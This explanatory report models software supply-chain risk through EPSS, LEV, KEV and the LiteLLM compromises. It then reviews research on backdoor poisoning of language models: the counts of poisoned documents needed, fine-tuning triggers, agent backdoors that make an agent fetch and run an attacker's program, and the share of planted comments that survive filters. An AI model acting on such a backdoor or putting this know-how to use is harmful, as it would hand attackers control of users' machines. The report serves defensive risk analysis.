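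The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the main attempt to predict which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, set up the group behind it in 2020, and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the group has 170 members. Each day, EPSS recalculates the probability that each listed vulnerability will be exploited within 30 days. It uses a machine-learning model with several thousand inputs, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely. The developers train the model on records from a few security companies that have sensors on their customers' networks.

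The current version of EPSS, the fifth, was released in June 2026. It covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the announcement by Empirical Security, which builds the model. On a test where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4. The test measures how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. It doesn't measure calibration, which matters most for a probability model. If a model is well calibrated, attackers go on to exploit about 10% of the vulnerabilities it scores at 10%. A model could rank every vulnerability correctly even if all its scores were twice as high as they should be. Empirical Security also improved the calibration, but the announcement gives no figure for it.

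EPSS counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, which matters for old and famous flaws such as Log4Shell, which affects a widely used logging package and has the maximum severity score of 10. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) suggests that those still scanning for Log4Shell are more likely to be stragglers, response teams and paid testers than serious criminals.

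The model also does not use past exploitation of a vulnerability as an input. When the developers tried including it, the model relied on it so heavily that vulnerabilities with no past attacks got very low scores. The developers wanted advance warning, so they left it out, and they advise users to let evidence of actual exploitation override the score. A flaw that attackers have used for a year can therefore have a modest EPSS score.

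To see which vulnerabilities attackers have exploited, many companies use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The list had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs, and now has 1,812, according to 0dayNews' *Vulnerability guides*. CISA lists a vulnerability only if it matters to the US government or critical infrastructure and has a fix or workaround. Attackers may well have exploited a vulnerability not on the list, particularly if it is in a specialised AI package that few government agencies use.

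### Deriving LEV

Mell and Spring wanted to estimate how much such lists leave out. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses a vulnerability's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed it being exploited.

They divide the time since the vulnerability's first score into windows of 30 days. Write N₁ for "no observed exploitation in the first window", N₂ for the same in the second, and so on. The probability of no exploitation in any of t windows is

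P(none) = P(N₁) × P(N₂ given N₁) × P(N₃ given N₁ and N₂) × … 

This is exact because each term is conditional on everything before it, as in the chain of attempt, entry and effect. The first term is 1 − e₁, where e₁ is the EPSS score on the first day of the first window.

The assumption enters at the next step. Mell and Spring replace each later term, such as P(N₃ given N₁ and N₂), with one minus the EPSS score at the start of that window. Subtracting the product from one then gives

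LEV = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₜ)

This is the "at least one" formula applied to 30-day windows instead of packages. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion. A variant called LEV2 divides each daily score by 30 and includes every day. It responds faster to changes in the scores but takes 30 times as long to compute.

Their example is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a customer-support plugin for WordPress websites. It has 20 windows from May 2023 to December 2024. The score started at zero, peaked at 0.16 in the tenth window and then fell back to around 0.05. The order of the factors makes no difference to the product, so the windows can be grouped by score:

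| EPSS score | Number of windows | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.95⁸ = 0.663 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 0.94⁴ = 0.781 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.13 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 0.84 |

The last window is one of the four at 0.06. It scored 0.08 but lasted only 21 days, so its value is 0.08 × 21/30, or about 0.06. The factors in the right-hand column multiply to 0.30, so LEV is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. By this estimate, exploitation is more likely than not to have happened, although no single month had more than a 16% chance of it.

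Each extra window can only raise LEV, but most EPSS scores eventually fall to almost zero. Otherwise, LEV would drift towards 1 for all old vulnerabilities.

### Is LEV a lower bound?

Mell and Spring write the equation with "greater than or equal to" and call LEV a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. A past attack makes another sighting more likely because it shows that the flaw is useful, that somebody has a working tool for it and that sensors can detect its use. If the true monthly chances are higher than the scores, the true probability is higher than LEV.

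This argument doesn't justify the step it is meant to support. It concerns vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, but each term in the product is the chance of no exploitation in a window given that there was none in earlier windows. For vulnerabilities that haven't been exploited, the argument supports the opposite conclusion. EPSS ignores past exploitation, so it gives similar scores to vulnerabilities with similar features, whether attackers use them constantly or have never used them. If the scores are right on average across both groups, they must be too high for the unexploited vulnerabilities, which makes LEV an overestimate.

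Suppose that 100 vulnerabilities each score 5% in all 20 windows, and attackers exploit five of them in every window. If they pick a new five at random each time, a given vulnerability has a 64% chance of being exploited at least once. If they keep using the same five, the chance is 5%. LEV gives 64% in both cases.

Attackers seem to keep using the same vulnerabilities. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities each month. The CVE list had about 274,000 entries at the start of 2025, so if 5% of them are ever exploited, that is 13,700. If both figures are roughly right, most of the vulnerabilities that attackers ever use are in use in any given month. This is suggestive at best, because the figures come from different years and different sensors.

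If the 20 scores for CVE-2023-1730 are accurate, they show only that the probability is between 0.16, the highest score for any one month, and 1. The increase from 0.16 to 0.70 comes entirely from the assumption about how the months relate to one another.

Mell and Spring warn that LEV could "amplify small dependent errors if the equation incorrectly assumes independence", and recommend that experts from several fields review each step. Errors in the scores are probably dependent, since the same model produces all the scores for a vulnerability from much the same inputs. If every score for CVE-2023-1730 were double what it should be, the correct LEV result would be 0.44.

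LEV might also be too low, because sensors miss some attacks and vulnerabilities older than EPSS have no scores for their early years. Mell and Spring estimate that 39,925 vulnerabilities in the whole CVE list have been exploited, or 14.6%, nearly three times the 5% in the earlier study. They point out that the older data contain more errors. It seems safer to treat LEV as a rough estimate that could be wrong in either direction.

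### How much LEV misses

Mell and Spring say that LEV's margin of error is unknown. To measure it, they would need a dataset that includes many vulnerabilities attackers have never exploited and records when attackers first exploited the others. No such dataset is public.

Mell and Spring compared LEV with CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. At least about 40% of the entries had an LEV of 0.1 or less. Mell and Spring argue that this is not necessarily a fault, because there are so many low-probability vulnerabilities that attackers are bound to use some of them. If 60,000 vulnerabilities each have a 1% chance of being exploited, about 600 will be, and even accurate scores could not have singled them out. That is fair, but it means that a low LEV should not reassure a company much about any particular package.

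Several hundred vulnerabilities had an LEV of almost 1, but many of them weren't on any of the lists that Mell and Spring checked. The lists may have missed them or excluded them on purpose, or LEV may be too high for the reasons above.

The paper suggests prioritizing repairs by giving each vulnerability the highest of its EPSS score, its LEV and its KEV status (1 if listed, 0 if not). This is sensible, but the result is not the probability of any one event, because EPSS refers to the next 30 days while LEV and KEV refer to the past.

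### Exploited somewhere and exploited here

EPSS and LEV both estimate whether anyone, anywhere, has seen an attack. A company wants to know whether an attack will succeed against its own system, which takes two more terms:

P(exploited here) = P(exploited somewhere) × P(an attack reaches this system, given exploitation somewhere) × P(it succeeds, given that it reaches the system)

Suppose one of the example system's dependencies has a vulnerability with an EPSS score of 10%. Suppose also that, if attackers exploit it, there is a 5% chance they try it on this company within the month and a 20% chance the attempt works. The probability of a compromise through this vulnerability is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1%, a hundredth of the EPSS score. The 5% depends on whether the package runs on a machine that outsiders can reach, and the 20% depends on whether the program ever calls the faulty code.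 Nobody publishes daily estimates of these two probabilities because they differ between companies.

When combining many scores, it is easy to overlook that each one estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere, not at a particular company. If the example system had 30 open vulnerabilities with an illustrative score of 2% each, and they were independent, there would be a 45% chance that attackers exploit at least one of them somewhere in the next month. The company could infer very little about its own risk from that figure.

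The same problem affects *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs*, which used EPSS scores as the chance of each step in an attack on a single water treatment plant. The scores could be far too high, because most attacks happen elsewhere. They could also be far too low, because an attack graph usually starts from the assumption that somebody is attacking this plant, and a skilled attacker who has chosen a target may succeed with a flaw that hardly anyone else uses.

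The scores also don't indicate whether a company can fix the flaw. Bissett (2026), in *EOL Risk Score vs EPSS vs CISA KEV*, points out that EPSS doesn't account for whether the maker still supports the affected version. A flaw in an abandoned package will probably stay unfixed, even if its score is low.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

Scores for known vulnerabilities don't help against a new malicious release, because nobody has reported it yet. The best evidence comes from detailed accounts of real cases. One of the fullest is about LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Programs that use LiteLLM usually hold passwords and keys for AI services, which makes the package attractive to attackers.

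*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account. On 27 May, somebody there accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and saw that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.

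On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service where LiteLLM keeps its code. A token is a string of characters that stands in for a login. This one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. It gave full access to every repository and did not trigger the extra identity checks that GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions. The attacker then added code to internal repositories that made the company's automated build jobs reveal their secrets, and so obtained two engineers' tokens.

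The attacker next tried to make the release process fetch the package from a malicious repository. The attacker could not get approval for this change, so they used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement. Normally an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Relaxing the rule may not have mattered much because, as Wang notes, someone with the owner's token could have removed it anyway.

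The malicious version appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and it was gone from PyPI by 13:23, after about an hour and three quarters. Copies packaged as ready-to-run Docker images stayed available until 14:20, about two hours and 40 minutes in total, because the company had to wake the people with access.

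Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports the security company Wiz's estimate that users downloaded the package about 49,000 times. The malware collected passwords and keys, and it ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this fits a known crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article appeared five days later.

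The October attack was LiteLLM's second compromise in seven months. In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process installed automatically, then used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), these versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Martin writes that Australian police have since charged two men over alleged membership of the group linked to the March attack, but that the October attacker is unidentified.

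Download counts don't give the number of victims, since one build server can download a package hundreds of times. Estimates of victims are much less certain than download counts. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK reconstructed the March attack and estimated that it affected over 430,000 automated build pipelines, more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. Some pipelines may have shared a stored copy of a single download, but the estimate probably also includes pipelines that could have installed the package and didn't. CloudSEK describes its figures as exposure that others still need to verify.

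### The chance of installing a malicious release

The incident suggests a simple model. Suppose a company's builds arrive at random at an average rate of b per hour, each build fetches the newest version of the package, and a malicious version is available for w hours. The expected number of builds in that time is bw. To find the chance of no builds at all, divide the period into n short slices, each with a chance bw/n of containing a build. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − bw/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−bw) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718. So

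P(install) = 1 − e^(−bw)

If a release is available for two hours, a company that builds once a day has bw = 2/24 and an 8% chance of building at least once in that time. With 24 builds a day, bw is 2 and the chance is 86%. The table also shows how long the releases in the two LiteLLM incidents were available. SC Media gives 40 minutes for the March incident, but PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the index.

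| Time available | 1 build a day | 4 builds a day | 24 builds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (March, SC Media) | 2.7% | 10.5% | 48.7% |
| 1 hour 43 minutes (October, PyPI) | 6.9% | 24.9% | 82.0% |
| 2 hours | 8.0% | 28.3% | 86.5% |
| 2 hours 32 minutes (March, PyPI) | 10.0% | 34.4% | 92.1% |

A company that built once a day and always fetched the newest LiteLLM would have had a 16% chance of installing at least one of the malicious releases during 2026. At 24 builds a day, the chance would have been nearly 99%. Build frequency therefore matters at least as much as how fast PyPI reacts, and a company can look up how often it builds.

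The model's least reliable assumption is that builds happen at random times. A company that schedules a build every hour will certainly run one in any two-hour period. Working hours matter even more. The October release was on PyPI from 4:40 to 6:23 in the morning in California, so a company there that ran its 24 daily builds between nine and five would have run none in that time. It was early afternoon in London, where a company with the same habits would have expected to run about five builds, with a chance of over 99% of running at least one.

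The rate b should include only builds that fetch a new copy of the newest version. Many companies use a lock file, which records the exact version of each package with a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents), so that the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute. The malicious versions in March averaged about 780 a minute, which suggests that 40–50% of installs were fetching the newest version. A company with a lock file is exposed only when it updates the file. If it does so at one random moment each month, its chance of picking up a malicious release that is available for two hours is about 0.3%.

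A lock file needs checksums as well as version numbers. Otherwise an attacker with access to a package could add a new file to an old release, and some users who asked for that version would get the new file. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI and security, notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

The formula can also be used to check the 0.1% annual chance per dependency in the example system. If all of that chance came from malicious releases that lasted two hours, and the company built once a day without a lock file, attackers would have to take over about one package in 80 every year (0.001 / 0.08 = 0.0125). At 24 builds a day, they would have to take over about one in 860. One in 80 seems far too high for ordinary packages, so a company that builds daily should probably use a chance lower than 0.1% for this kind of compromise.

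### What delaying updates does

A company can also set its installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. A delay of d hours shortens the time in which the company could install a malicious release from w to w − d, or to zero if the release is removed within d hours. In both LiteLLM incidents, a three-day delay would have reduced the chance of installing the malicious release to zero, however often the company built its software.

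The benefit of delaying installation depends on how fast somebody finds the problem. If a malicious release stays up for five days instead of two hours, a company that builds once a day and doesn't delay has a 99% chance of installing it. A three-day delay lowers that chance only to 86%.

Willison calls such delays probably the best defence at present, but they depend on somebody else spotting the attack. In March, PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, and 13 users eventually reported the package. If every user waited three days, some of those reports might also come three days later. Delays would still help somewhat, because PyPI also works with security researchers who scan new releases without waiting for an attack to affect them. PyPI automatically blocked a malicious release of another package, Telnyx, after reports from people it trusts, although that took three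 hours and 42 minutes.

A delay also postpones fixes for known vulnerabilities. EPSS scores allow a rough estimate of the added risk. Suppose that the example system receives 20 security fixes a year, each for a vulnerability with a 5% EPSS score, and that when a vulnerability is exploited somewhere, it leads to a successful attack on this company one time in 100. An EPSS score covers 30 days, and a three-day delay is a tenth of that, so the delay adds 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% to the annual chance of compromise. All these inputs are illustrative.

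Delaying updates is much riskier if attackers are already using the vulnerabilities and the system is easy to reach. With a 50% monthly chance of exploitation and a 20% chance that it leads to a successful attack on this system, the same delay adds about 18%. A delay should therefore have an exception for urgent fixes. CrowdSec reports that US federal agencies now have 72 hours to fix the most dangerous exploited flaws on publicly exposed systems, so a three-day delay would use up all the time allowed. According to PyPI, the popular update tools Dependabot and Renovate already skip the delay for security updates by default.

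### Knowing what is installed

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of every package in a piece of software, with its version. A company that had one for each of its systems on 21 October could have searched them all for LiteLLM 1.107.0 in minutes. This would have helped the company change its stolen passwords sooner. It had little time to do so, because the attacker was testing credentials less than three hours after PyPI blocked the release. The list would not have lowered the chance of installing the malicious version.

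A bill of materials can easily omit important information. Attackers got into LiteLLM in March through Trivy, a tool used in LiteLLM's build process. Trivy wasn't part of the package, so a list of the package's contents would not have included it. Lists made at release time also don't record which machines fetched which version and when, which the exposure model needs. CloudSEK didn't publish its reconstruction of who had been exposed in March until August.

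These lists also provide the number of dependencies to use in a model. The 48 AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined declare an average of about 97 direct dependencies. Counts are hard to compare across programming languages. JavaScript programmers tend to publish many tiny packages where Python programmers would publish one larger one, so a JavaScript program can have several times as many dependencies without relying on more code or people. To publish a malicious release, an attacker has to take over an account or a release process, and a single account or process often controls many packages. The number of separate accounts and processes that can publish a system's dependencies may therefore be a better measure of its exposure than the number of packages.

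### Why counts of malicious packages mislead

Dividing the number of malicious packages on an index by the total number of packages can give a badly wrong base rate for a company's dependencies. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of the malware published there arrives as new packages. Some have names that resemble popular ones, and others depend on the attacker persuading somebody to install them. Malicious releases of widely used packages, like those of LiteLLM, are the exception.

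Dividing the number of malicious packages by the number of packages in an index can greatly overstate a company's risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an index has 500,000 packages and attackers publish 5,000 malicious ones in a year. Of these, 4,995 are new packages that no established project uses, and five are takeovers among the 10,000 packages that companies commonly depend on. The rate that applies to the company is then 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. With the example system's 200 dependencies, its annual chance of installing a malicious release that lasts two hours is about 0.8% with one build a day and 8.3% with 24. Dividing 5,000 by 500,000 instead gives a rate of 1%, and the "at least one" formula then gives an 87% chance that the 200 dependencies include a malicious one. That estimate is about ten times too high for a company with 24 builds a day and more than 100 times too high for a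 company with one.

The 4,995 new packages are a danger, but the chance of installing one depends on how often the company adds dependencies, not on how many it already has. If it adds 20 a year and, for illustration, one in 10,000 of these additions is a mistyped name that leads to malware, the annual chance is 0.2%.

A useful base rate would come from counting malicious releases of established packages over a fixed period and recording when each one appeared and disappeared. The LiteLLM and Telnyx cases provide three durations, from one hour 43 minutes to three hours 42 minutes, but they are on record because people found the releases quickly. A malicious release that nobody has found yet would have been available for much longer. LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026 are not a guide to the average package either, because LiteLLM is on record only because it was compromised. These cases give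 reasonable values for how long a detected release stays available, but they are little help in estimating how often attackers take over a typical package. That rate still has to come from a proper count or from expert judgement.

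## How likely is training data to be poisoned with effect?

A malicious package can do harm as soon as somebody installs it, but poisoned documents do harm only if enough of them reach training (the entry term of the chain) and the model then learns the intended behaviour (the effect term). It helps to consider the effect term first, because it determines how many documents are enough.

### From percentages to counts

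Until 2025, researchers mostly described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They tested four attacks. The first made the model write gibberish after a trigger, the second made it reveal its private instructions, and the third was meant to make it answer harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or a false claim over a true one.

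Each model then went through post-training, the shorter stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards; the exception was the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests. The gibberish attack persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so their results couldn't show whether the success of poisoning depended on the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. Large models looked fairly safe on the assumption that the percentage mattered, because 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to place.

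Souly and colleagues separated the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. They repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

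Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

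| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens, 600M model | Share of tokens, 13B model | Backdoor learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | No |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Yes, at every size |
| 500 | 0.007% | 0.0003% | Yes, at every size |

A percentage threshold can't explain why the attack failed on the smallest model with 100 poisoned documents but worked on the largest with 250. The poison made up nearly nine times as large a share of the smallest model's data.

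The earlier result is also consistent with an effect that depends on the number of poisoned documents. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% of the data was a million tokens. At the average document length that Souly and colleagues used, 1,680 tokens, that is only about 600 documents.

All 24 models trained with 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor. This is strong evidence that the effect term is high, but it doesn't show that the term is 100%. If the true success rate were 88%, all 24 models would still learn the backdoor about one time in 20. We also know the threshold only roughly, because nobody ran the experiment with 150 or 200 documents.

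In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It took somewhat more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

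### Why the risk model should use a count

Under a percentage rule, an attacker must place at least εN documents in a dataset of N, where ε is the required share, so a dataset ten times larger requires ten times as many poisoned documents. Under a count rule, the attacker needs a fixed number m regardless of the dataset's size. A larger dataset then makes the attack easier, if anything, because it draws on more pages where somebody could plant a document.

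Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need no more poisoned examples than smaller ones because they can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data in their training. This can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the clean data for a model of the same size also made little difference. Ordinary text probably does little to weaken a backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger.

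The count rule applies to backdoors and shouldn't be extended to every kind of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with varying shares of corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. So an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does need a percentage. That is much harder to achieve on a large dataset, and the developer is more likely to notice the result.

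### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

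attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For an 80% success rate, it gives about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The formula is only a summary of the range they tested, and they warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's weights, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

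Two 2026 papers broadly support using a count of poisoned examples for fine-tuning, and both report results that are unfavorable to defenders. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested up to 50 poisoned examples on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. It found that fewer were needed to backdoor a model with 7 billion parameters than one with 1.5 billion, though it tested the higher counts on the larger model with only one random seed each.

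*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 sequences of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name "Michael". The sequences contained no German, so a filter looking for German text would have found nothing. Training on the poisoned examples alone had almost no effect, but mixing them with clean examples of the same kind produced a backdoor. The model probably needs examples without the trigger to learn that the trigger matters. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the training set contained. A count threshold is therefore a reasonable simplification, but an analyst shouldn't assume that clean data always dilutes poison.

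### Does the backdoor survive later training?

A company that trains a poisoned model further on clean data may weaken the backdoor without knowing it was there. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor's success rate started at nearly 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. How quickly it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues tried only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. In the fine-tuning experiments, when all the poison came at the beginning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero.

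Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works faster. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia similar training brought it almost to zero. However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose examples that counteracted it. A developer without that knowledge would have to rely on general safety training happening to cover it.

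Their main experiments stopped before post-training, so the threshold of 250 poisoned documents applies to models that companies would train further before release. They also tested only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. They leave more complex behaviour in AI agents, which take actions as well as write text, for later work.

### A contrary result for AI agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned web text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. Because the attacker could change that program at any time, the backdoor would give them lasting control over any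 machine where it worked.

One kind of trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could come up naturally on some companies' machines. The most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes and stated that the trigger calls for the command. Imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command were much less effective.

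In the results below, an attack counts as working on a prompt if the fully post-trained model produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Poisoned documents | Model size | Trigger | Prompts where the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6B and 1.7B | Rare string | 0% |
| 250 | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6B and 1.7B | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4B | Rare string | 1.4% |
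| 50,000 | 1.7B | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4B | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 4B | Rare string | 10.5% |
| 500,000 | 4B | File path | 92.7% |

This result differs from the finding that 250 documents are enough, mainly because the behaviour was harder to learn and the backdoor had to survive three stages of post-training. Document length explains part of the difference. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of the longer documents contain as much poisoned text as roughly 2,000 of these. The fairer comparison is therefore with the rows for 2,500, but those runs did hardly any better.

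The single-seed runs are too noisy to show whether this attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack worked far better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion one. The smaller model had trained on fewer clean documents, which would fit a percentage rule, but chance could also explain the gap. Even with 500,000 poisoned documents, three runs of the 1.7-billion model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84%. Hu, Hu and colleagues report no test of that trigger on the largest model between 250 and 500,000 documents, so the threshold for their most effective attack could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

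Counting the best of 32 attempts also gives a higher success rate than counting one. With 500,000 documents and the largest model, single attempts succeeded 50.9% of the time for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, roughly 40% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain prompts. The single-attempt rate is a better estimate of how often a given request will trigger the attack, unless an attacker can keep trying, in which case the 32-attempt rate is better.

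The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. The agent backdoor became stronger with model size at the highest poisoning rate, and Hu, Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are much larger, to be at least as vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used poisoned comments to make models prefer one of two companies, and found that fine-tuning removed more of this bias in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. There may be no single trend with size, since the first attack hid a command behind a trigger and the second shifted a general preference.

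A risk model should therefore use a separate threshold for each behaviour. 250 documents of the tested length make the effect term close to 1 for the gibberish backdoor before post-training, but the same number makes it close to zero for the agent backdoor.

### How many documents get in?

Early researchers of web-scale poisoning looked for places where one person could alter a lot of training data cheaply. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the contents themselves. If an address expires, an attacker can buy it and put something else there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M this way, or around 40,000 of its 400 million images.

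Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia, because dataset builders use copies made at regular intervals. An attacker can edit a page just before the copy is made, and the bad version stays in the copy even if an editor corrects the live page minutes later. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

These studies established that poisoning was practical, but they concerned well-known sources and didn't measure how much of the poison got through the filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measured this for comments on ordinary web pages. Its estimate of 0.13% is the product of three rates. Software found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. When the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion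 to plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The first of these factors makes the attack look harder than it is, because an attacker can see whether a page has a comment section and skip the pages that don't. The chance that a comment on a suitable page survives is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. An attacker would need about 6,300 such comments for an average of 250 to survive, compared with 192,000 attempts on random pages.

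Other features of the study make the attack look easier than it is. The researchers didn't post on live websites, so their figures don't account for comments that moderators or spam filters would remove. Their poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents used to establish the 250-document threshold were many times longer. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each surrounded by other people's text on a web page, would create the same backdoor.

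Some developers also routinely use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In the paper's tests, this removed the signal from gibberish attacks, the type with the best-established threshold, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

For most combinations of document and behaviour, the figure for entry or the figure for effect doesn't exist yet.

### The chance of reaching the threshold

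Suppose, as a simplification, that a backdoor works only if at least 250 poisoned documents remain in the training data. An attacker plants 1,000, and the filters keep each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k remain is the number of ways to choose k documents out of 1,000, multiplied by qᵏ(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. Summing this over k from 250 to 1,000 gives the chance of reaching the threshold.

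| Chance of keeping each document (q) | Chance of at least 250, if independent | Chance of at least 250, if all share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | below 0.01% | 20% |
| 0.22 | 1.3% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.28 | 98.5% | 28% |
| 0.30 | above 99.9% | 30% |

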